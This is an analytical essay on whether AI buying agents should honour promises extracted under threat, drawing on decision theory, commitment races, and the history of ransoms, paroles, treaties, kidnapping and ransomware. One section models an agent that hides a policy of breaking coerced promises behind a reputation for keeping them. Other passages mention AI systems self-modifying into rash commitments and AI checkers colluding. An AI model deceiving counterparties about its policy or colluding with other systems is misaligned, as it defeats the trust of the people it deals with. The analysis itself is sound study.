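A supplier deciding whether to threaten a retailer needs to predict whether the retailer will pay, regardless of whether it should. An agent known for keeping coerced promises can attract threats, but one known for breaking them may lose the goods if a supplier threatens it anyway. Which reputation does less harm depends mostly on how many threats suppliers would stop making if they expected the agent to break its promises.

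### The captive who cannot promise silence

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both men want the prisoner to be able to bind himself to silence, but they may find no way to do it. As a desperate remedy, Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess a secret that could be used to blackmail him or, if he has none, do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then ruin him if he talked.

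Schelling makes the same point about companies, which have a legal "right" to be sued. Companies don't want to be sued, but one that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because its promises would be worth little.

The power to make a binding promise also has a drawback, since, as Schelling notes in a footnote, someone who can't make an enforceable promise may be safer from extortion. His example is the secret ballot. A voter who can't prove how he voted will have trouble selling his vote, but for the same reason nobody gains much by threatening him.

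The ability to promise silence is therefore valuable to the captive once he is locked in a cellar. But he might have been safer before the kidnapping if everyone knew that captives always talk, because kidnapping would then be riskier.

Those who make threats also need to make credible promises. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that ransomware works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Technology that lets AI agents make binding commitments would help honest traders, but it would also let extortionists and their victims rely on each other's promises.

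### What each reputation costs

Suppose two retailers use different buying agents. Suppliers know that one agent, the keeper, gives in to threats and later pays what it promised. They also know that the other, the breaker, never pays afterward, so they won't release goods in return for its promise. Assume for now that suppliers can't demand the money in advance.

Before each sale, the keeper faces a threat with probability a_K. Each threat costs its retailer D, the sum promised, so the expected cost per sale is a_K × D. The breaker faces a threat with probability a_B. The supplier then carries out the threat with probability c, which costs the retailer H, so the expected cost per sale is a_B × c × H. Breaking is the cheaper policy when

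a_K / a_B > cH / D.

If D is $10,000, H is $100,000 and c is 0.3, the right-hand side is 3, so a retailer should prefer the breaker if suppliers would threaten the keeper more than three times as often as they would threaten the breaker.

Suppose suppliers threaten the keeper before 20% of sales and the breaker before only 2%. Threats then cost the keeper's retailer an average of $2,000 per sale and the breaker's retailer $600. If both agents instead face threats before 5% of sales, the keeper's retailer loses $500 per sale and the breaker's loses $1,500, because the breaker's reputation no longer prevents any threats and its retailer still loses some of its goods. When the two rates are equal, the formula reduces to the rule for a single deal, which is to pay if the chance that the supplier would withhold the goods is above one in ten.

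The rates probably differ. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that giving in to extortion encourages other people to try it, whereas a successful bargain gives nobody a reason to harm you. But a reputation for breaking promises mainly discourages contrived threats. A struggling supplier will default whatever the agent's reputation is, so c is close to 1. If a retailer faces such a supplier before 1% of its sales, the keeper costs the retailer an average of $100 per sale and the breaker costs it $1,000.

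The value of c also depends on who makes the threat. Ellsberg (1968) notes in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it, which makes threats hard to believe. A supplier with a single customer has little reason to accept that harm once the customer has refused, unlike one with hundreds of customers and a reputation to protect.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI agents, although the history of ransoms gives some idea of how threats respond when victims stop paying.

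### Cash demands and lost rescues

The model omits demands for immediate payment. A supplier that distrusts the breaker's promise can demand $10,000 before it ships, and an agent with access to the company's bank account can send the money in seconds. Suppose the breaker still faces its original threats before 2% of sales and also pays a $10,000 demand before another 15%. It then costs the company an average of $2,100 per sale, slightly more than the keeper's $2,000. To benefit fully from its reputation, the breaker must also refuse to pay in advance, and suppliers must know that it refuses.

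The model also leaves out the cost of a bad reputation in other deals. When suppliers threatened the keeper ten times as often, the breaker saved its retailer $1,400 per sale. But if an honest supplier won't pay for air freight during a dock strike because it distrusts the breaker, the retailer is $90,000 worse off. If this happens more than about once in 64 sales, it wipes out the saving.

An agent could try to break only the promises it made under threat. But honest suppliers may not trust it to judge which ones those are, because it saves its principal $10,000 whenever it classifies a request as a threat.

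### An agent that hides its policy

The cheapest policy in the model is to have a reputation for keeping promises made under threat but to break them anyway. Suppliers would threaten this agent before 20% of sales, but they would accept its promises and release the goods, and it would then pay nothing. This works only until suppliers find out, and each unpaid supplier finds out as soon as the money is overdue and can warn others.

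A person might get away with this once or twice. An AI agent would find it harder, partly because suppliers can test it before they have much at stake. A supplier could demand a $20 surcharge on a small order and see whether the agent pays, then repeat the test with different wording and from different accounts. But a careful deceiver would pay small surcharges and break only large promises, so passing these tests is weak evidence that an agent would keep a promise to pay $10,000.

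Suppliers may also be able to copy the agent. Many agents run on models that anyone can pay to use, but a supplier first needs to know which model it is facing. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a way to identify the model with multiple-choice questions. Researchers put each question to every candidate model many times and record how often each model picks each answer. They then question the unknown agent and work out which model was most likely to give its answers. Suppose one model picks the first option on a question 80% of the time and another picks it 50%. If the agent picks it eight times out of ten, the first model is about seven times as likely as the second to give those answers.

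Ordinary conversation can also reveal which model an agent uses. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a method that identified an agent's model family and size 98% of the time. A supplier could then run its own copy of the model through the whole scenario, including the threat, the delivery and the overdue invoice. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), proves that this ability can increase trust and cooperation.

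A copy of the public model will not include the retailer's private instructions, which may contain the policy on threats. Talking to the agent reveals those instructions only imperfectly. The best method in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* for recognising an agent's instructions scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The copy also won't show what the retailer's accounts department will do when the invoice arrives. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that even someone who had inspected an AI system's inner workings would need considerable resources to make sure that the system had not already arranged something relevant elsewhere.

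Wide deployment makes secrecy harder still. If 1,000 retailers use the same agent and 200 of them promise payment under threat before the holiday sales, about 200 suppliers will be waiting for their money in January. One person's broken promise reveals little about other people, but when one copy of the agent breaks a promise, the supplier learns something about every copy. A retailer that has never broken a promise could get a bad reputation because it uses the same agent as one that has.

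Honest agents benefit when others can see their policies. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. The players were programs, and the more information they received about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. One of the programs cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it.

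Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check each other could use such knowledge to collude. Their experiments are less informative about extortion, because neither player in a Prisoner's Dilemma demands money. A supplier that can read the retailer's policy might use it to confirm that the retailer will reimburse the air freight, or that a threat will work.

### The driver and the blackmailer

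An agent that keeps its promise has to pay when paying no longer gets it anything. Decision theorists study this difficulty with a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a ride to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1 million.

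Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what each act would cause. In the city, paying would cost the agent $1,000 and bring no benefit, so it keeps the money. But the agent can foresee this while still in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay. If it promises anyway, the driver detects the lie and leaves.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory as a replacement. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the result of a calculation that a good predictor has already done. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that get the same result for the same sum. When the agent imagines refusing to pay, it must also imagine that the driver predicted the refusal and left it in the desert. Being left there is much worse than losing $1,000, so the agent pays.

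Updateless decision theory leads to the same choice. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an updateless agent as one that makes the choices its past self would have agreed to commit to. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly have committed to paying.

Paying can be the better policy even when the driver often misjudges who will pay. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) considers a driver who mistakenly rescues 30% of the people who will refuse to pay. Refusing then has an expected cost of $700,000. If the driver also misjudges 30% of the people who will pay, paying has an expected cost of $300,700. With these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time.

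Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmail case in which an agent should refuse. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1 million each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to lose $1 million, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

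When the blackmail letter arrives, an agent that follows causal decision theory compares paying $1,000 with losing $1 million, and pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw this. An agent that follows functional decision theory reasons that she would blackmail it only if it were disposed to pay, so it refuses even after receiving the letter.

Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer rarely makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents that would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 a payer always loses. If her error rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the agent pays. This is the same comparison as in the model of the keeper and the breaker. Here the blackmailer threatens every payer and always carries out her threat if she isn't paid, and the harm is 1,000 times the payment, so refusing costs less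 if she threatens fewer than one refuser in 1,000.

The agent pays the driver but not the blackmailer because the driver would let someone who won't pay die, while the blackmailer would leave that person alone. In the retailer's case, the supplier that replaces flooded stock is like the driver. It ships because it expects the money, so the retailer's agent should pay. The supplier that bluffs about withholding goods is like the blackmailer. It would have delivered on time to an agent it knew would never pay the surcharge, so the retailer's agent should refuse, and should still refuse when the invoice arrives after the sale.

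### Is it rational to refuse after the letter arrives?

Many philosophers reject functional decision theory. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that some situations reward irrational choices. An agent may end up richer because it is disposed to act in a certain way, but that doesn't show that acting that way is rational.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* retells a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill that shows how much functional decision theory can demand. An agent must choose between two transparent boxes, the first containing a live bomb and the second a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. A predictor that is almost never wrong put the live bomb in the first box because it expected the agent to choose the second. It would have left the first box empty if it had expected the agent to choose that one. An agent following the theory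 chooses the first box and burns to death, because agents disposed to choose that box almost always find it empty.

A buying agent would be in a milder version of this position if a supplier wrongly expected it to give in. Refusing would be the right policy, but the agent would know that this refusal would cost its retailer $100,000.

A retailer can avoid much of this dispute by deciding in advance. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a follower of causal decision theory can also make commitments. Suppose the retailer instructs its agent in January to refuse all contrived surcharges, and suppliers can find this out. The instruction causes fewer threats in June, so causal decision theory supports giving it. The choice of theory matters more for an agent that has no instructions and must decide how to respond once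 a threat has arrived.

### When the driver looks like a blackmailer

The driver's price makes the distinction less clear. If the driver is 99% accurate, the hitchhiker does better by paying than by refusing at any price up to almost $990,000. A driver who knows this could ask for $900,000, even if she would have made the trip for $1,000. She is still rescuing someone, but she asks for the other $899,000 only because she expects the hitchhiker to agree. The tug master who offered "£1,000 or no rope" was in a similar position. An agent therefore needs a policy on how much to pay as well as whom to pay.

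The answer also depends on whether we evaluate the policy from before or after the kidnapping. Suppose Schelling's captive has promised silence and the kidnapper has let him go. If the captive takes the kidnapping as given, the kidnapper resembles the driver, since he would not have released someone he expected to talk. If the captive reasons from before the kidnapping, the kidnapper looks more like the blackmailer, because he might not have kidnapped anyone if he thought that captives always talk. An updateless agent would reason from before the kidnapping, so to decide whether to stay silent, it would have to estimate how many kidnappings depend on captives keeping their word and how many captives would die if they didn't.

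Finally, some threateners don't consider whether a victim has a policy of refusing. A criminal might send the same demand to 10,000 companies without checking which of them pay. A company's policy of refusing then has almost no effect on whether it receives the demand, so functional decision theory may favor paying if the demand is small and the threat is real. Extortionists who do consider their victims' policies therefore have a reason to pretend they don't, for example by using a simple program that sends demands and can't read replies.

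### Racing to commit first

In the blackmail case, the blackmailer adjusts to the agent's policy, but she would do better if the agent had to adjust to hers. If she could bind herself to publish unless she got $1,000, and the agent learned of this before settling on a policy, it might decide to pay.

Schelling saw that a threat can't move someone who has already committed to refusing, so the threatener can only bring about a disaster for both of them. But appearing obstinate helps only if the person does so before the threatener commits.

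In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI systems could therefore rush to commit before they have thought carefully. He compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, but if both do this at once, they crash. AI systems might be able to commit more easily than people, because they could do so by changing their own code.

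In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems want to prevent bullying, so each modifies itself to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. Their formulas for fairness differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war.

The dispute over "exceptional" freight costs could end the same way. The retailer's agent has committed to refusing any surcharge outside the contract, and the supplier's agent has committed to shipping nothing until the retailer pays what the contract allows. They interpret the clause differently, so the goods stay in the warehouse and the retailer loses $100,000, although neither side meant to extort anything.

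Functional and updateless decision theory do not remove this danger. DiGiovanni explains that an updateless agent ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other side's demand. If both agents do this, each chooses without responding to the other's choice, as in the game of Chicken, and each may refuse to swerve if it expects the other to. An agent that never gives in to threats can't assume that the other side will notice and give up, because the other side may be ignoring the agent's policy for the same reason.

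*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI system could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, though he still thought a version of the proposal might stop small disagreements from turning into disasters.

Kokotajlo himself is unsure how serious the problem is. Ordinary commerce offers some protection, since two firms that will trade again next month usually have time to talk and a reason to compromise. The risk is greatest when agents commit quickly and can't back out. Some people also want to redirect threats toward surrogate goals, so that a threat does less damage if it is carried out.

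### Giving in some of the time

An agent that always refuses suffers losses when a supplier carries out its threat, but always giving in invites more threats. A compromise is to give in with a probability just low enough to make threatening unprofitable. DiGiovanni discusses a version in which an agent commits to a fair demand and is more likely to reject an unfair one the more unfair it is.

Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. The second player thinks $5 each is fair but is offered only $4. If she accepts with probability just under five in six, the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer an even split. She still gets $4 most of the time, whereas a player who rejected every unfair offer would get nothing.

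The same calculation works for the bluffing supplier from the earlier example, which earns $10,000 by delivering at the old price and loses $6,000 by defaulting. If the retailer agrees to the surcharge, the supplier earns $20,000. Suppose that the supplier is no longer bluffing, because it has bound itself to default if the retailer refuses. If the retailer gives in with probability y, the supplier expects to earn

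$20,000 × y − $6,000 × (1 − y).

The supplier expects less than $10,000 from making the threat when y, the probability that the retailer's agent gives in, is below about 61.5%. At 60%, the supplier expects $9,600 and does better by delivering as agreed. If the supplier makes the threat anyway, the retailer's expected loss is $46,000, compared with $100,000 if its agent always refuses.

An advantage of this policy is that small disagreements rarely end in disaster. Suppose higher fuel prices have raised the supplier's costs to $200,000, the same as the contract price. The supplier asks for $10,000 under the freight clause, but the retailer's agent thinks $8,000 is fair, which would leave the supplier with a profit of $8,000. The agent can accept the full $10,000 almost 87.5% of the time without giving the supplier a reason to overstate its claim.

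The policy has serious practical problems, though. The agent must know roughly what the supplier would gain from a surcharge and lose from a default, and the supplier must believe that the agent will really refuse 40% of the time. Even then, the supplier may ignore these odds if it makes a fixed demand and expects most buyers to give in. A retailer that loses $100,000 because of a random choice by its software may also not accept that as a good reason for the loss.

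The retailer must also give in less often if the supplier might be bluffing. A supplier that carries out only 30% of its threats loses less on average when the retailer refuses, so the retailer must give in less than about 32% of the time to deter it. If the supplier never carries out its threats, it loses nothing when the retailer refuses, so the retailer can deter it only by refusing every time.

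This limits what an agent can achieve by deciding at random whether to keep a coerced promise. If the agent promises an extra $10,000 and draws lots over whether to pay only after receiving the goods, the supplier earns its ordinary profit even if the agent refuses, and a 5% chance of payment is worth another $500 to it. To discourage threats in this way, the agent must draw lots while the supplier still has the goods and would lose money by keeping them.

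## What do ransoms, prisoners' paroles and peace treaties show?

Rulers, armies and courts have deliberately upheld promises made under threat, mostly because they expected to need such promises again. A prisoner can go home if his captor can rely on his word, and a defeated country can stop the fighting if the treaty it signs is binding. Evidence on the opposite policy of refusing to give in comes mainly from kidnappings. Researchers disagree about whether refusal reduces the number of threats, but it is fairly clear that hostages fare worse when their governments refuse.

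### The duke and the dagger

In 681 BC the rulers of two Chinese states, Qi and Lu, met to seal an alliance. Qi had beaten Lu in three battles, and the frightened duke of Lu had given up territory for peace. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote almost six centuries later, a Lu general named Cao Mo pulled a dagger on Duke Huan of Qi during the ceremony and demanded the land back. Duke Huan agreed, and Cao Mo threw the dagger away and calmly returned to his place among the ministers.

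Duke Huan was furious and wanted to break his word. In the Chinese Text Project's version of *Biographies of Assassins*, his adviser Guan Zhong told him that this would give him a moment's satisfaction but lose him the other lords' trust and support. The duke handed back everything Lu had lost. Sima Qian adds in another chapter that the other lords came to trust Qi when they heard about this, and accepted the duke as their leader within two years.

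The duke was in the same position as the retailer after its sale. The threat was over, he had not yet done what he promised, and Qi was strong enough to keep the land. Guan Zhong was concerned about the other lords and didn't claim that the duke owed Cao Mo anything. The lords might have excused the duke for breaking a promise made at knifepoint, but they could not tell which of their own agreements with Qi he would later call coerced. Qi also had reason to avoid arguing that coerced agreements don't bind, since it had gained some of the land from a ruler who was afraid of it.

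Keeping the promise could have encouraged others to threaten the duke, but few enemies got close enough to do it with a dagger. A buying agent is easier to threaten because anyone can send it a message. The story is also weak evidence that keeping such promises benefits the one who keeps them, because an older chronicle, the *Zuo Tradition*, describes the meeting without mentioning a dagger, and the attack may never have happened.

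### Prisoners who gave their word

A prisoner of war on parole goes free in return for a promise, usually not to fight again in the same war. Once he is home, his captor can't reach him to enforce it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 bound paroled prisoners on their personal honor and forbade their own governments to ask them for any service that would break the promise. A paroled prisoner recaptured while fighting again lost his right to be treated as a prisoner of war and could face trial.

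Article 21 of the *Geneva Convention (III) Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, adopted in 1949, still lets a captor release prisoners on parole, as far as the laws of the prisoners' own country allow. It also forbids forcing a prisoner to accept parole. The article is better known as the legal basis for holding prisoners, but most of it is about parole, according to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies POW Volume Symposium*.

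That last rule makes parole a doubtful example of a coerced promise. A captor may lawfully hold enemy soldiers until the fighting ends, so a prisoner who refuses parole remains in lawful captivity. On Chwang's account, the captor is making an offer, like a court that lets a shoplifter avoid a week in jail. Parole shows that a promise given in captivity can be worth upholding when the captivity is lawful, but it is little help in judging promises made to kidnappers.

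Honoring parole gives armies little extra reason to take prisoners, because they already do so to weaken the enemy. But it may encourage soldiers to surrender. In the American Civil War, both armies agreed in 1862 to parole prisoners within ten days of capture, and Union commanders came to suspect that some of their men were surrendering to go home. The next year Ulysses Grant paroled nearly 30,000 Confederates at Vicksburg. The Confederacy soon declared many of them released from their promise, which the Union disputed, and some were fighting again within months. The prisoner exchange system was already breaking down, largely because the Confederacy refused to treat Black soldiers as prisoners of war.

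When a country forbids parole, its captured soldiers have to stay in the camps, and the captor has to feed and guard them. The United States has accepted this hardship for its soldiers, and since 1955 it has instructed them in its military code of conduct not to accept parole.

Under the Lieber Code, the Union's rules of 1863, an officer who gave his parole without his government's approval had to return to captivity, and was free of the promise only if the enemy refused to take him. He therefore could not keep his freedom while disowning the promise he had made to get it. The retailer could similarly return the goods, but not after selling them.

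### Ships that bought their freedom

Eighteenth-century captains could buy back a captured ship on credit. In April 1748 the *Hanover*, a Guernsey privateer (a private ship licensed to capture enemy vessels), took a French merchant ship, the *Marquis du Fresne*. The two sides agreed on a ransom of £1,000, and the French master, Simon Turbé, signed a bill in which he agreed to be the hostage for payment. The Priaulx Library's *A ship's captain is taken hostage, April 1748* reproduces the bill.

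The Law Dictionary's *Ransom* explains that the usual ransom contract came in two copies. The captured ship carried one as a safe conduct for the rest of its voyage. The captor kept the other, the ransom bill, which recorded the promise to pay at a later date. According to the treatise section *Sec 2730 Ransom Of Vessels And Support Of Prisoners*, the safe conduct also protected the ship from the captor's allies, and courts enforced a ransom draft if the person it was drawn on had properly accepted it. They also upheld a captain's promise to pay a seaman's wages if the seaman served as the hostage.

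Once the ship had been captured, both sides gained from this arrangement. The owner kept the ship and its cargo. The privateer got its money without having to use some of its own crew to sail the captured ship to a friendly port and risk its recapture on the way. But besides the promise, the privateer had a hostage, so the threat continued until the money arrived. For a time, it could also sue in an English court.

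English courts eventually rejected these claims, and in 1782 Parliament banned the ransoming of British ships. *Prohibiting the Ransoming of Ships* concedes that the practice was common but concludes that it "operates more to the Disadvantage than for the Benefit" of British subjects. The act voided ransom contracts and imposed a £500 penalty on anyone who made one, which any member of the public could sue to collect. For ships already abroad, the ban took effect after two months if they sailed from a European port and after four months if they sailed from farther away, presumably to give their masters time to hear about it.

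The ban went further than the law of duress, which lets the victim choose to keep the agreement. Under the ban, the victim could not keep it and faced a fine for trying. Parliament mentioned "great Abuses" without describing them, but one likely problem was that paying to save one ship put others at risk, because the privateer still had its full crew and could go straight after the next British ship. Ransoming also gave the Royal Navy no chance to recapture the vessel.

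Enemy privateers still had reason to attack British ships after the ban, because a captured ship and its cargo were valuable even without a ransom. The ban could at most make each capture slower and less profitable. The owner who would gladly have paid £1,000 lost the ship instead, and the crew went to prison.

### Treaties signed by the losers

Peace treaties are the largest class of coerced promises that the law has upheld. A defeated country signs because the winner will otherwise keep fighting, and it then has to give up land, disarm or pay for years. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that fear caused by a formally declared war did not cancel a promise between the warring states. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), Emer de Vattel argued that no peace treaty would be secure if fear were an excuse, because almost any loser could say it had signed out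 of fear. He made an exception for ruinous terms imposed by a conqueror, which he said the victim could renounce when it was able to.

The rule that coerced peace treaties were binding let wars end, since a winner that expected the loser to repudiate the treaty had a reason to keep fighting until the loser could never recover. But it also let an aggressor turn a military victory into a legal right. As long as going to war was itself lawful, lawyers had no good way to treat the threat of war as illegitimate.

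That changed after states renounced war as an instrument of policy in 1928 and accepted the United Nations Charter in 1945. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the Charter's principles. (A separate article covers coercion of a state's envoy.) Such a treaty is void from the start, and the victim can still object after acquiescing for years, whereas the buyers of the ship in *North Ocean* lost their objection after eight months.

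Wars can still end with binding treaties. The article covers only unlawful force, and article 75 preserves obligations that an aggressor incurs because of lawful measures taken against it. A country that fights off an invasion can therefore hold the invader to terms accepted under pressure. Chwang similarly says that a country that started an unjust war must keep its surrender agreement.

Economic pressure was more controversial. A group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover it, while others feared that nearly every treaty between a rich state and a poor one would then be open to challenge. The conference left it out of the article and condemned it in a separate declaration. Judges have been strict about proof. In 1973 the International Court of Justice considered Iceland's complaint that Britain had used its navy to get a 1961 fisheries agreement. The court accepted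 that an agreement made under a threat of force is void, but found the accusation too vague and upheld its jurisdiction under the agreement.

It is hard to say whether the new rule prevents wars. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that conquest became much rarer after states outlawed war, partly because other states stopped recognising what conquerors took. But nuclear weapons and new alliances arrived in the same period, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the treaty rule. When an aggressor does win, the rule hurts the people of the defeated country, because their government can't offer a binding promise to make the attack stop.

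Many of these promises would not have lasted without further threats. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 because the Allies were ready to resume the war. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 after Germany fell behind on reparations.

### Kidnappers and governments that refuse

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of refusing to concede is *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which say they never concede; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. In its statistical model, the monthly number of kidnappings varies randomly around an underlying rate. That rate can shift at dates estimated from the data, and it can depend on how often earlier kidnappers got what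 they wanted.

For 2001–2013, they found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For the longer period from 1978, the increase was 26% to 57%. The 87% figure is for the United States and Britain, and is an estimate of the increase those countries avoided by mostly refusing concessions. An earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), also found that past concessions generated more new kidnappings than any other factor in its model.

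The countries differed less in practice than in their reputations. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, cites figures from the 2016 study that show concessions in 10.7% of cases with American hostages after 2000, and in 23.8% of cases with hostages from the ten paying countries. Neither group closely resembles an agent that always pays or one that never does. Even if the 87% applied to the keeper and the breaker, suppliers would threaten the keeper about 1.9 times as often as the breaker, well short of the three times at which breaking became cheaper for the retailer.

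Jenkins, who had studied hostage negotiations at the RAND Corporation since 1972, was more sceptical after reviewing the evidence. He found no correlation between a country's ransom policy and how often kidnappers took its citizens. A terrorism database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 cases with British victims, 143 with French and 108 with German. The United States and Britain, which have the firmest policies of refusal, therefore top the list. *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017), from the policy institute New America, covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and also found that citizens of countries that pay were not taken at disproportionately high rates.

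Both findings can be true. Jenkins and New America compared how many people from each country were kidnapped, while Brandt and colleagues estimated how many more kidnappers would have taken under a different policy. Americans may top the list because so many of them are abroad and their government has so many enemies, and kidnappers might still have taken more people if it had paid ransoms. Jenkins accepts this possibility, and also notes that many kidnappings of Europeans after 2001 happened in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find.

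The 2016 estimate may also overstate how much concessions encourage kidnapping. A group that is good at kidnapping will both win more concessions and take more hostages, so its successes could come before a rise in kidnappings without causing all of it. On the other side, eight cases a year are too few to rule out a deterrent effect.

Deterrence also requires a kidnapper who knows his victim's nationality, knows and believes the government's policy, and wants something that the policy denies him. Jenkins gives reasons to doubt each of these conditions. Kidnappers often grab whoever is nearby. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118, and most of them were probably criminals who did not care whether a government or a family paid. Other kidnappers wanted publicity, which they got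 whether or not the government made concessions.

American policy was also inconsistent. The government let families and companies pay, let other governments release prisoners in exchange for Americans, and in the 1980s secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. A retailer's policy would be just as inconsistent if its buying agent refused every surcharge while its managers approved them by phone.

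Case histories suggest that concessions do encourage more kidnappings, at least where the police are weak. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the kidnapped American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Argentina's government refused to concede, so guerrillas kidnapped company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The refusal had protected officials partly by moving the threat to people who would pay. Uruguay refused too, and kidnappings there continued for a while. Jenkins believes the kidnappings ended in each country because the groups responsible were destroyed, sometimes by brutal means.

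Hostages suffer when their governments refuse to pay ransoms. Jenkins reports a West Point study in which jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. In New America's data, eight in ten European Union hostages held by jihadists went free, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Refusal may also prolong captivity. *U.S. Hostage Policy*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, found that Americans were held twice as long as others when their release depended on a ransom. Jihadists' hatred of the United States must explain some of this difference, but France, which reportedly pays, also has enemies among them and gets more of its people back.

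A government that refuses to pay a ransom lets the current hostage suffer to protect future travellers. A retailer that refuses to give in to a threat may be protecting its own future sales, which makes the choice easier to justify. But if 1,000 retailers use the same agent and its developer sets it to refuse all threats, one retailer may lose $100,000 so that the other 999 receive fewer demands.

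### Ransomware

Ransomware attackers lock a company's files until it pays, and often steal copies as well. They make the same demand of thousands of organisations, so ransomware resembles threats against AI agents more closely than kidnapping does.

Victims now pay much less often than they used to. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with attackers, said 85% of its cases ended in payment in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Its clients are not a random sample, and official figures do not give a payment rate. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects reports from banks, counted about $1.1 billion in payments for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. Reported incidents fell only from 1,512 to 1,476, but banks are unlikely to hear about many of the victims who refuse, so we can't tell from this count whether attackers were giving up.

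Fewer victims pay ransoms, partly because backups have improved and partly because attackers break their promises. In 2024 the American health-payments company Change Healthcare paid about $22 million to a gang that then disappeared with the money. A partner who had carried out the attack said he had not received his share and still had the data, and a second group demanded another ransom. As stories like this spread, paying becomes less attractive even to victims who have no principled objection to it.

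Several governments have gone further and banned ransom payments by public bodies. North Carolina did so in 2021, and also forbade public bodies to negotiate with attackers. Florida followed in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and would require other businesses to report a payment before making it. Patients and residents would suffer much of the harm if a hospital or council could not restore its systems.

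Italy and Colombia outlawed kidnap ransoms for a time, but Jenkins says the bans had little apparent effect and warns that a ban may just drive negotiations underground. A partial ban could also repeat what happened in Argentina, with attackers turning from the hospitals to private firms that can still pay.

### Cash now and promises later

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs nearly always demand payment before they release hostages or unlock data. Their victims face the retailer's first decision, whether to give in while the supplier still has the goods, so evidence from these cases can help estimate how often those with a record of giving in are threatened and how much harm follows refusal. It also shows that people who make threats can switch to victims who are more likely to give in, which the comparison between the keeper and the breaker leaves out.

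Evidence from ransoms is much less useful for the second decision, whether to keep a promise once the threat has ended. A family that refuses to pay a ransom risks the hostage's life at that moment. A retailer that breaks its promise after the sale already has its goods, and the harm falls on whoever next needs a supplier to trust the same agent. Kidnapping data contain hardly any cases of this kind, because few kidnappers release a hostage in return for a promise to pay later. In ransomware cases, the attacker is the one who promises to do something after the victim pays.

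Ransom bills are a closer comparison, even though a hostage served as security. British ship masters could make a credible promise to pay in the 1740s but could not lawfully do so in the 1790s, when Britain was again at war with France. Historians could compare how many captured British ships French privateers released, burned or took into port in each period to estimate how much a victim loses when nobody will accept its promise.

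## Who is bound when an AI agent agrees under threat?

When an AI agent makes a contract, its user is the party to it. The supplier would therefore claim the $10,000 from the retailer, which would have to argue duress. The retailer could probably do so even though only a program received the threat. But no court appears to have decided such a claim by early December 2026, so lawyers have to predict the result from the rules on automated contracts and a few cases about software errors.

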